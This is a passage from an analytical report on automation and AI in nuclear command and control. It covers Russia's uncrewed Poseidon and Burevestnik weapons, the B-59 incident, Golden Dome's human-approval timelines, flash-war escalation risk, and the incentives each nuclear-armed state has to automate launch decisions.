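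Hruby and Miller still rank reliable communication as the most beneficial and least risky use of AI in nuclear command, partly because American and Russian doctrine both allow for a nuclear response to an attack on critical infrastructure. If a network can recover within minutes, leaders have less reason to treat the damage as the start of a nuclear war. They advise armed forces to try the technology first on ordinary military networks, where a mistake would do less harm.

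### Russia's uncrewed weapons

A ballistic missile flies without a crew for about half an hour. Russia is developing two nuclear weapons that would travel without a crew for much longer. President Putin announced both in March 2018 and presented them as an answer to American missile defences.

Poseidon is a 24-metre nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a weapon for striking coastal targets after the first exchange of a nuclear war, with a claimed range of 10,000 kilometres and a claimed depth of 1,000 metres. *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (El Cronista, 2026) gives a possible top speed of about 185 kilometres an hour. At that speed, Poseidon would take about 54 hours to travel its full range. At a quarter of that speed, which would probably be quieter,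 it would take about nine days.

In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its reactor ran for "a certain period of time". He did not say how far the Poseidon travelled or how it navigated. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine built for the weapon, reportedly carries six and first went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs that Nilsen cites. It still had to finish its trials before the navy could accept it.

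Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports that, according to Russia's top general, it flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025 and completed all its planned manoeuvres. Its average speed would have been about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner. TWZ's *Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Long-Range Test Claimed By Russia* (2025) could not confirm the claim at the time, but *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, says that Norwegian military intelligence later did.

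The Burevestnik missile's earlier test record was poor. The Moldovan broadcaster PRO TV Chișinău's *Armele nucleare cu care Putin amenința Occidentul, în impas* (2026) cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative count in which only two of at least 13 tests were even partly successful. An explosion during a 2019 test killed five people. In August 2026, two aircraft that track missile tests arrived at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia tests the missile. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) said this might mean another test was coming.

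It is also unclear whether either weapon is ready for use. PRO TV Chișinău reports that Putin declared both ready in 2025, but that there is little independent evidence about their real status. Liang and Karamitsu report that after the October test Putin said the armed forces still had to build the facilities for Burevestnik and work out how to use it.

### Steering a weapon and choosing to attack

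A weapon can navigate by itself without choosing its own target. Hruby and Miller call a nuclear weapon fully autonomous only if it could change course, avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return home without human involvement. In 2021, they thought no existing nuclear weapon met this standard. They expected people to set Poseidon's detonation point before launch, because its warhead was too large to need much precision, and they judged it "probably" semi-autonomous. Russia had not disclosed how much autonomy either weapon would have, and the 2025 test announcements did not settle the question.

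If Hruby and Miller are right, Poseidon doesn't remove anyone from the decision to attack. The crew of the Khabarovsk would still receive the order and launch the weapon. That would change if Russia wanted to use Poseidon against an aircraft carrier. Because the carrier moves, the weapon would have to recognise it by itself, perhaps days after last receiving instructions.

Navigation can go badly wrong even when people have chosen the target. A torpedo that was one degree off course for 10,000 kilometres would end up about 175 kilometres from its target, possibly near another city or country. It would have to correct its course deep under water, where it could not receive satellite navigation signals. Burevestnik could receive them, but an enemy could jam or fake them.

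The long journey creates a further danger, because a war can change or end while the weapon is on its way. A government might launch a Poseidon on Monday, agree to a ceasefire on Tuesday and be unable to recall the torpedo before it arrives on Wednesday. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a torpedo a kilometre down would have to rise or trail a long antenna to receive a recall order. Nobody outside Russia seems to know whether Poseidon can do either.

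| Weapon | Time on the way | Who is on board | Can people stop it after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missile | About 30 minutes | Nobody | No |
| American bomber based at home | 8 to 12 hours to its firing point | A crew | Yes, until it releases its weapons |
| Burevestnik | 15 hours in the 2025 test | Nobody | Not known |
| Poseidon | 54 hours at full range and claimed top speed | Nobody | Not known, and difficult at depth |

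Hruby and Miller report that Burevestnik is supposed to be able to stay in the air for days and perhaps loiter. If Russia launched one to wait near its target, the most important thing would be how it was programmed to act when it received no signal. During the Cold War, American bombers could fly towards the Soviet Union under instructions to turn back at a set point unless they received a valid order to attack. People would still make the decision if the missile followed the same rule. But if it were programmed to attack unless somebody recalled it, it would be a dead hand, and jamming its radio would be enough to start a nuclear war.

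The United States has kept crews on its nuclear bombers. According to Hruby and Miller, the Air Force planned for its new B-21 to be able to fly without a crew, but only on non-nuclear missions. A drone, like a crewed bomber, could be recalled if its radio link held. But when the equipment doesn't work as its designers expected, a crew can report a failed radio, recognise a garbled message or follow the rule about turning back.

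Hruby and Miller mention a proposal by the nuclear policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams to ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Regulating recall is sensible, but the words "fully autonomous" could exclude Poseidon. If people set its target in advance, it may not count as fully autonomous, even though nobody can stop it for two days. Hruby and Miller prefer a ban on all fully autonomous nuclear weapons for now, partly because they think other states could verify it more easily, but that ban could exclude Poseidon for the same reason.

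### What would a state gain by removing the crews?

Even if sending and checking the order took no time, the United States would save only about four minutes on Blair's timetable. Against a missile from a nearby submarine, this would let the first silo missiles launch just before the attack arrived, at minute 11 instead of minute 15. In a slower ICBM attack, the silo missiles can mostly escape anyway. Saving four minutes would make no difference against a torpedo that takes days to arrive.

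Removing launch crews wouldn't reduce staffing much either. The United States has about 45 Minuteman launch centres, so only about 90 officers are on duty in them at any time. Automating the guarding of the weapons could reduce staffing more. Hruby and Miller suggest that drones and robots could take over patrols and that automated guns could replace some of the guards who respond to intruders. Such a system might kill someone by mistake, but it could not launch a missile.

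Survivability is a better reason to remove the crew. A weapon without a crew can go deeper, travel longer and make one-way trips. If it can also evade missile defences, a state may be more confident that its retaliation would get through, which Hruby and Miller consider potentially stabilising. But they think the weapon's unpredictability tends to cancel this benefit, because an enemy who can't tell where it is going may assume the worst.

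A leader who distrusts his subordinates may also want to make sure nobody refuses an order. Hruby and Miller imagine an automated system that controls the timing of a launch and acts as a backup if people do something unexpected. The Soviet command rockets went further by firing missiles without their crews. But where any two crews can launch a whole squadron, as in the United States, a leader would gain little by replacing the crews.

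### The submarine B-59

The best-known case for keeping crews comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down and the heat inside was hard to bear.

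Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. After talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be aboard, Savitsky calmed down and surfaced. Orlov's original account describes a conversation, although popular versions describe a formal vote in which Arkhipov refused his consent. Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came later, when the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft fired close to it. Other Soviet veterans doubted that Savitsky came near to firing the torpedo, and they disagree about whether his orders would have allowed it.

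In 1962, the frightened captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 could physically have fired a nuclear torpedo without Moscow's permission. A lock that needed a code from Moscow would have removed that danger, even without Vasili Arkhipov, the officer credited with dissuading him. Nobody on board refused an order from Moscow, because Moscow had not sent one. So although people often cite B-59 as proof that crews prevent nuclear war, the case supports withholding the codes from crews at least as strongly as it supports trusting them.

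The B-59 incident is much better evidence against a machine that acts when it loses contact. The crew had heard explosions and could not reach their leaders, crude versions of the two signs that Perimeter was designed to detect. An onboard program with a simple rule to fire under those conditions might have fired. Arkhipov and Savitsky could ask whether the explosions were really an attack, and surface to check.

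There is much less evidence about crews who receive a launch order, because no president has given one since 1945. John Bordne, a former American airman, said that missile crews on Okinawa received a mistaken launch order with valid codes on 28 October 1962. In his account, their senior officer became suspicious because the forces were not at the highest alert level and some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union, so he delayed the launch until a new message cancelled the order. Other veterans of the unit say this never happened.

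If Bordne's story is true, the officer succeeded because he knew something that wasn't in the codes. The same was true of Petrov, who judged a warning rather than an order. A state that keeps its launch crews as a safeguard should therefore give them information from outside the chain that sends the order, such as the current alert level, or a direct line to another command post. Without this, crews can do little more than a program that compares codes, except watch each other.

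## Do fast conventional weapons and missile defences force the pace?

How long a leader has to make a nuclear decision depends partly on systems outside the decision loop. A missile shield can protect his command post long enough for him to wait for better evidence. An enemy's shield, combined with software that finds his missile launchers, can make him believe he has to fire early. Missile defence also works much faster than nuclear command, and armed forces already let machines decide when to fire interceptors.

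### Why missile defence already relies on machines

Governments accept automation in missile defence because firing too late can result in the loss of a city, while firing at a false track usually just wastes an interceptor. Firing at a false track can also kill people, as it did in the Patriot shootdowns.

How much a person can contribute depends on when the interceptor has to hit the missile. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases. The last column is an inference from how long each phase lasts.

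| Phase | Length | What the defence sees | Time for a person to approve a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes, less for some solid-fuel missiles | A bright exhaust plume | Seconds |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | A warhead among debris and possible decoys | Minutes |
| Terminal | Under a minute | A warhead falling through the air | Enough, if approval comes during midcourse |

The boost phase, while the engine burns, is an attractive time to intercept a missile because it is easy to see and has not yet released decoys, which travel exactly like a warhead in the vacuum of space. But the launch is the first thing the sensors detect, so a person can't prepare for the shot by watching the missile beforehand, as they can in the terminal phase.

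### Seventy-five seconds

According to *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026), a solid-fuel missile typically burns for about 170 seconds, but one launched from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150. Even a fully automatic defence probably couldn't fire until 45 seconds after ignition, and it would usually need at least another 30 seconds to establish that the rocket was a long-range missile on an attacking course. That leaves 75 seconds for the interceptor to reach the missile before it burns out.

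If a person took a further 30 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor would have 45 seconds to reach its target instead of 75. At constant speed it would cover 40% less distance, and the area within its reach would shrink by 64%, so the defence would need almost three times as many interceptors. The number needed would probably be higher still, because an interceptor also needs time to accelerate. The American Physical Society did a similar calculation for interceptors based near North Korea, where 30 seconds of decision time cut their reach by about 135 kilometres and left nowhere safe to put them.

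Interceptors in orbit don't need a base, but they circle the Earth, so only a few are over the launch site at any moment. Lamb estimates that a defence with 30 seconds to assess the situation would need 4,000 of them to stop one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 to stop ten. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that stopping ten missiles would take far fewer, 7,800 satellites, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The two probably assume different missiles and interceptors. On either estimate, giving humans more time to decide is expensive because it requires more interceptors.

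An officer could still press a button within the 30 seconds, but he would be approving a conclusion that software had reached from a few seconds of data. He could have more control by deciding beforehand, for example by switching the defence on for one region during a crisis.

Lamb warns that such haste makes interceptors more likely to fire by mistake, for instance at a rocket carrying a satellite. A correct shot can also have terrible results. The American Physical Society, whose study group Lamb chaired, points out that breaking a missile's engine may leave the warhead intact. A warhead headed from North Korea to the United States could then fall on China, Russia or Canada and explode there. The timing of the interception affects where the warhead falls, so a program that set the timing would also determine which country was endangered, without anyone's approval.

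### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

Golden Dome is the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that it has two stages. The first, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". The second, due by 2035, will add technology that is not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

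Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first stage of Golden Dome could be modest, consisting mainly of the interceptors already in Alaska, some Patriot and other Army batteries, and extra protection for STRATCOM and Washington. The Alaskan interceptors hit warheads in midcourse, when a person has minutes to approve a shot.

Golden Dome officials have started with the software. The first two large tests checked command programs and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November the deputy director said that the command system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that few details are available.

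The orbiting interceptors are much less certain. In April the Space Force announced that twelve companies were building prototypes under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. They must pass four tests, with flights beginning in 2027. Guetlein said in August that all of them looked set to pass the first. Bloomberg's sources later said the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing software to control the interceptors (Interfax-Ukraine, *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*). Guetlein has told Congress that boost-phase interceptors in space "will not go into production" if they prove unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

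Golden Dome as a whole is short of money. Guetlein puts its cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that does everything Trump ordered. In November, senators proposed $9.4 billion for 2027, about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted, according to MeriTalk. The United States is therefore least certain to build the part of Golden Dome that would most need to fire without human approval.

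### Who turns the dial?

In his clearest statement about human control, in August, Guetlein said he wants to let operators choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a fight speeds up (Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). In September he said control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. Mark Piper, a NORAD general, went further in April and called for an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

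The promise of full human control in peacetime fits badly with boost-phase defence. A surprise attack would come while the system was still set to full human control, and a person would have to approve each shot within seconds or the interceptors would arrive too late. If the Pentagon wants orbiting interceptors to stop a surprise attack, it has to let them fire automatically in peacetime, when nearly every rocket launch is harmless.

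Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger that judgement in the system. They support Golden Dome and work in the industry that hopes to build it, yet they say no contract so far has bought the rules connecting a sensor to a weapon. They want the government to write those rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's civil-defence service, which can warn the public of an attack within seconds of a radar detection, with no person involved.

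A false shot could do more harm than a false siren, though, because it could destroy another country's rocket, while a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. The rules for Golden Dome may also be a long way off. In October the deputy commander of the task force preparing to operate it said that "there's a lot we still have to figure out", according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). His staff had been working on a concept of operations with about 300 people since February.

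### Attacking missiles before they launch

Trump's order also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Military planners call this "left of launch" because it falls to the left of the launch on a timeline. An attacker might hide malicious code in a missile's components, jam the signal that carries the launch order, or bomb the launcher.

Sabotage has to start long before a war, and its results are hard to measure. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, and that many test missiles had failed since. New missiles often fail without sabotage, so these failures are weak evidence that the attacks worked. The North Korean government could not tell sabotage from bad engineering either, or be sure that its remaining missiles would work.

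A solid-fuel missile can be ready to fire within minutes of leaving its shelter, so a state that wants to bomb it before it launches has to decide almost at once whether the crew is preparing for an attack or an exercise. Software could make that judgement faster, but it would rely on weaker evidence than launch on warning requires, because no missile would have been launched yet.

Many teams in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues turned to pre-delegation or automation because they feared being cut off from their nuclear weapons. That fear is a stronger reason to automate retaliation than fear of hidden code, which is a poor reason because it should make people trust software less.

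### Finding launchers and submarines

States put missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy cannot find them all. Kimball warns that AI could detect and continuously monitor these forces, and that a state might then lose confidence in its ability to retaliate.

Mobile launchers are vulnerable to continuous tracking. Software that compares pictures, radar images and intercepted signals might follow the same launcher for days and pass its latest position to a weapon already in flight. The state that owns the launcher can respond with decoys, tunnels and jamming.

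Submarines are harder to find, and the search relies mainly on sound. Software can pick a faint engine noise out of a recording of the sea, but only if a microphone captured it, so progress depends on the number and quality of the sensors at least as much as on AI. Specialists disagree about how soon such progress might come, as McGuire and Vaddi do about American submarines.

A disarming attack also has to work almost perfectly. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is only 12%. Even at 99% per launcher, at least one survives in almost one attack out of five.

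### How these systems add up

An attacker doesn't need to destroy every launcher if its missile defences can stop the missiles that survive. Defences too weak to stop a full attack can therefore still frighten a large nuclear power. The numbers below are invented and describe a state with 100 mobile missiles that each carry one warhead.

| What the attacker has | Missiles or warheads it stops | Warheads that still arrive |
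|---|---|---|
| Poor tracking | 36 destroyed on the ground | 64 |
| AI tracking | 81 destroyed on the ground | 19 |
| AI tracking and sabotage | A further 5 fail to launch | 14 |
| AI tracking, sabotage and a small shield | A further 11 intercepted | 3 |

The same shield would have let through 53 of the 64 warheads in the first row, but it stops most of the retaliation once tracking and sabotage have reduced it to 14 warheads.

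The leader of the threatened state can keep most of his deterrent by launching on warning. If he fires all 100 missiles before the attack lands, sabotage stops 25 and missile defences stop 11, so 64 warheads arrive instead of three. But he has to decide within minutes, and he may be the attacker's first target. If he expects to be killed or cut off before he can give the order, he has a reason to let officers or a machine launch for him.

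A state facing missile defences has alternatives to automating its launch decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the Congressional Budget Office's view that the strategic effects of a shield depend on how an adversary perceives it and chooses to respond. The adversary could rely on the few warheads that would get through, since even three could destroy three cities, which may be enough to deter any sane attacker. It could also build more missiles or different ones. Russia presented Poseidon and Burevestnik as its answer to American defences, and the American Physical Society thinks those defences encourage both Russia and China to build more and newer weapons. Kimball expects the loss of confidence in retaliation to lead to larger forces or pre-emptive strikes, and doesn't mention automated launch. So far the visible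 response to missile defence has been more weapons, although automation would be much easier to hide than a new missile.

A missile defence can ease the pressure on its owner to decide quickly. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* points out that Trump's order lists guaranteeing America's second-strike capability among its aims. If the first stage of the defence could stop a few missiles aimed at Washington, a president would have less reason to decide before the radars had confirmed an attack. But the same defence could make a Russian or Chinese leader feel that he had less time.

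### Targeting in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the best recent example of AI speeding up conventional attacks. American forces hit at least 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, about 360 a day, or one every four minutes.

An American government commission, which Kimball quotes, predicted this kind of gain in 2021. Data usually passes through a series of people on its way from a sensor to a weapon, and the commission expected AI to automate some of those steps.

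The total doesn't show how carefully people checked each target. If 50 officers each spent ten hours a day on reviews, they could give every target about 84 minutes, while five officers could give each one about eight. The same tempo could therefore allow a serious check or only nominal control, depending on staffing and on how much of the work people did before the war.

This war was also very different from a disarming nuclear strike. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so attackers who missed a target one day could strike it the next. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear-armed state would need to hit nearly every launcher within minutes, before the surviving ones could fire. A high daily total is poor evidence that anyone could do that. A nervous government may still conclude that someone could, because it can see how fast the strikes came but not how many targets the software missed.

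### Could fast systems escalate before anyone intervenes?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that the speed and autonomy of military AI create new paths to escalation. The fear is that two automated systems, each following sensible rules, will react to each other and turn an incident into a battle before a person understands what is happening.

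An exchange escalates, at any speed, when each side replies with more force than it received. If every reply is 20% stronger than the move before it, the twentieth is about 38 times as forceful as the first move. If every reply is 20% weaker, the exchange dies away. Both people and machines can make the mistake of replying too strongly, but people replying every six hours have five days to notice it before the twentieth reply. Machines replying every ten seconds would reach it in little more than three minutes.

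The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index was at one point down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, for the day before recovering most of the loss. Regulators traced the worst of it to a fund company's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

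Some features of the 2010 flash crash carry over to war. Trading programs reacted to each other's behaviour instead of to what the companies were worth, and no single firm could see the whole pattern. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted trying to move prices by placing orders he meant to cancel, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. An enemy who had learned what triggers an automated defence could deceive it in a similar way.

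The analogy fails on recovery. All the trades in those contracts went through one exchange, which could stop everybody at once, and the authorities later cancelled thousands of share trades made at absurd prices. Two armed forces have no common authority that could stop them both, and the destruction can't be reversed. However, ships, aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, while trading programs exchange contracts in thousandths of a second. Nuclear forces also still wait for a human order. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyber operations and missile defence, where machines can act on each other almost instantly.

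Such a clash could still affect the nuclear decision. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and weapons across all the armed services includes nuclear command. Kimball warns that a state might mistake a cyberattack on shared systems for an attack on its nuclear arsenal. If automated defences attacked those systems within seconds, the leader would first learn of the clash from a report that his nuclear communications were failing.

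A state can build its own version of the five-second pause, but how much the delay matters depends on which weapons it applies to. An interceptor travelling at five kilometres a second loses about 25 kilometres of reach for every five seconds it waits. A strike on enemy territory can usually wait much longer, so a state could let its interceptors fire automatically and still require a person to approve any strike on the ground.

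## Which nuclear-armed states have most reason to automate?

A state has more reason to automate nuclear decisions if an enemy could destroy its weapons or kill its leaders, if its geography gives it little warning of an attack, or if only one person can authorize a launch. These conditions differ widely among the nine nuclear-armed states.

There is little public evidence of whether governments have acted on such reasons. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, studied the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers and found few official details about their plans for advanced AI. All five saw value in using it to detect threats and support decisions. They also stressed human oversight, though they may not mean the same thing by it. The other four nuclear-armed states have disclosed even less.

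In the table, "official" marks what a government has stated and "inferred" marks what outsiders have deduced. The warning times are rough, unofficial estimates. Over short distances, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path flies for about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *R* is the distance in metres and *g* is 9.8. This gives flight times of 3.4 minutes for the 200 kilometres between Seoul and Pyongyang and 6.3 minutes for the 690 kilometres between Delhi and Islamabad.

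| State | Exposure of forces and leaders | Shortest warning, minutes | Who can order nuclear use | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Large, varied force; long-standing fear of decapitation (inferred) | 10–15 | President (official) | Perimeter on duty (official); its autonomy unknown |
| United States | Exposed silos, hidden submarines | About 15 | President (official) | AI analyses data (official) |
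| China | Smaller force, growing fast (inferred) | 10–15 | Chairman of the Central Military Commission | New warning system (inferred); AI in nuclear command unknown |
| North Korea | Small force; leader an obvious target | 3–4 | Kim Jong Un, or a command he empowers (official) | "Automatic" strike in law (official); machine unknown |
| Pakistan | Mobile missiles close to a stronger enemy | 6 or less | National Command Authority (official) | Unknown |
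| India | Mobile missiles, few submarines | 6 or less | Council led by the prime minister (official) | Unknown |
| Britain | At least one submarine always at sea (official) | 10–20 | Prime minister (official) | None known |
| France | Submarines and aircraft (official) | 10–20 | President (official) | None known |
| Israel | Very small territory; submarines (inferred) | About 10 | Unknown | Unknown |

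### Russia

Russia still has the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, as General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missiles, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview. He said Perimeter's own rockets could deliver a launch signal to missiles that headquarters could not reach. His account is official evidence that Russia has automated the transmission of a launch order. It does not establish who or what would give the order, and former Soviet officers disagree about this.

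Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of the same force, said in 2018 that Russia had improved the system. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with President Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines. Medvedev got this reaction without disclosing anything about how the system works, which supports the view that a leader can gain from hinting at such a machine whether or not it is fully automatic.

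There is no official statement that Russia's Perimeter system uses modern AI. AI Frontiers quotes President Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", but he was talking about AI in general. In ChinaTalk, Vaddi lists the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia, as states that have publicly committed to human control over nuclear use.

Russia's published nuclear policy lists reliable data about a missile attack as a possible ground for nuclear use, so Russia would benefit from faster warning. But its warning system became more fragile in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. Software can't replace a broken radar, and a program that treated the loss of a radar as the start of a nuclear attack would have raised a false alarm. The damage gives Russia a stronger reason to maintain a system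 that waits for nuclear explosions before acting.

### United States

McGuire recalls in ChinaTalk that in 2021, while working at the White House, he suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials thought the idea was strange and asked why anyone would do that. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that the officials he dealt with had no plan to use AI this way. A Pentagon spokesperson has since said that the department is not considering it.

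McGuire also rejects the opposite extreme of keeping AI out of NC3, because he expects it to be hugely useful for detection and early warning. STRATCOM already uses AI to interpret data, but adoption so far looks modest. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon. That fits with what they told War on the Rocks, which was that the department had used AI most notably in intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

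The United States has little reason to automate the launch decision. Its submarines can retaliate after an attack, and McGuire says the country is highly confident that its forces would follow a valid order, so it gains little by replacing them with machines. The assumption most likely to change is that the submarines would survive. Vaddi thinks that even a 10% increase in the risk to them might alter how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

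Vaddi also describes how people could lose part of their role after the president's decision. If the president approved an option for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then found the launchers by themselves, the president would have approved the attack but not each strike. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system can do this today, and treats it as a question for perhaps thirty years from now.

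### China

For decades China kept a small nuclear force and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, it is now moving towards launch on warning. It has built about 300 new missile silos, along with warning satellites and large radars, and has practised launching before an attack lands. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. The equipment is well documented, but the change of policy is an American inference. China still officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise leaves unclear whether it would wait for enemy warheads to explode before launching.

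China has reason to worry about its silos because its arsenal is small, at about 600 warheads, or 16% of the American total, according to AI Frontiers. China can also design its new warning system around modern software from the start, while the United States has to fit software into old networks.

Launch on warning is hard to combine with China's rule that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Officers would have to reach the chairman, Xi Jinping, within minutes, and outsiders don't know who could act if he were dead. He may not want to delegate to his missile generals, since he replaced the two most senior officers of the Rocket Force in 2023. China therefore has good reasons to want automated retaliation, but there is no public evidence that it is building it.

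The best-known evidence against such a programme comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study by three Georgetown University researchers of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests from a larger collection using keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

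The claim that none of the requests concerned nuclear decisions comes from AI Frontiers. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. The requests were also unlikely to reveal a nuclear programme, because they were unclassified, included no major weapons systems, and mostly had small budgets and deadlines of a few months. The military was especially trying to reach companies that had not worked for it before.

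Suppose there is a 50% chance that China has a secret programme for automating nuclear decisions, and a 5% chance that such a programme would leave a trace in these requests. Finding no trace would then lower the chance that the programme exists from 50% to about 49%.

The requests are more informative about the steps before a decision. Some asked for software that would use news, social media and business data to predict political tensions and support strategic decisions, a modern counterpart to the KGB's VRYaN model. Probasco and colleagues add that the Chinese military sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. A military that doubts its officers' judgement may let them rely heavily on a machine's assessment without deciding to remove them from the decision.

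Many other requests were for AI that could find submarines, for example by recognising them in sonar recordings. If this worked, China's AI could give the United States reason to worry about its own second strike.

### What "automatic" means in North Korea's law

North Korea has the most explicit public rule about retaliating without its leader. The state news agency, KCNA, presented the country's new nuclear law as defensive in *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). Under the law, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to KCNA's English version, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

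These words are official, but their meaning is unclear. "Automatically" could mean that a machine detects the attack and sends the launch order, or that officers have standing orders to fire without asking again, much as American commanders did under Eisenhower.

The rest of the evidence points to standing orders, which are decided in advance and which officers can carry out. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst, told Reuters that the wording might mean a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed. North Korea's forces also rehearse nuclear strikes. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, infers from these simulations that the forces have become skilled at command and at authenticating orders. Those skills would matter less if a machine sent the order and fired the missiles.

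North Korea's revised constitution makes the human role clearer. Kwon (2026) reports in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* that Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use to a national nuclear command body. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, relays a South Korean newspaper's account of how this fits with the 2022 law. By that account, Kim appoints the command's members, and its head could decide on retaliation under the authority Kim had delegated. A person would therefore still make the decision, despite the title of Bulin's article.

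South Korea released the text of North Korea's revised constitution in May 2026 and was the only source for it until North Korea published the constitution in November. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the text South Korea released probably combined amendments from several sessions of parliament. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea's publication confirmed the changes described in earlier reports. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists Kim's stronger authority over the nuclear forces among the main changes.

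The automatic strike was already in the 2022 law, though some coverage made it sound new. Fox News described it in May 2026 as part of an updated policy, but the sentence it quoted closely matches that law. Bulin links the constitutional changes to two events earlier in 2026, the American capture of Venezuela's president in January and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. Those events may have encouraged Kim to put delegation into the constitution, but they can't explain the automatic strike clause, which was already more than three years old.

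The trigger in the North Korean clause is more worrying than the word "automatically". It requires only an attack that endangers the command system, whereas Perimeter required nuclear explosions. A cyberattack or a conventional missile strike on a headquarters might be enough. An officer would have to judge whether the danger was real, possibly after losing contact with everyone who could confirm it.

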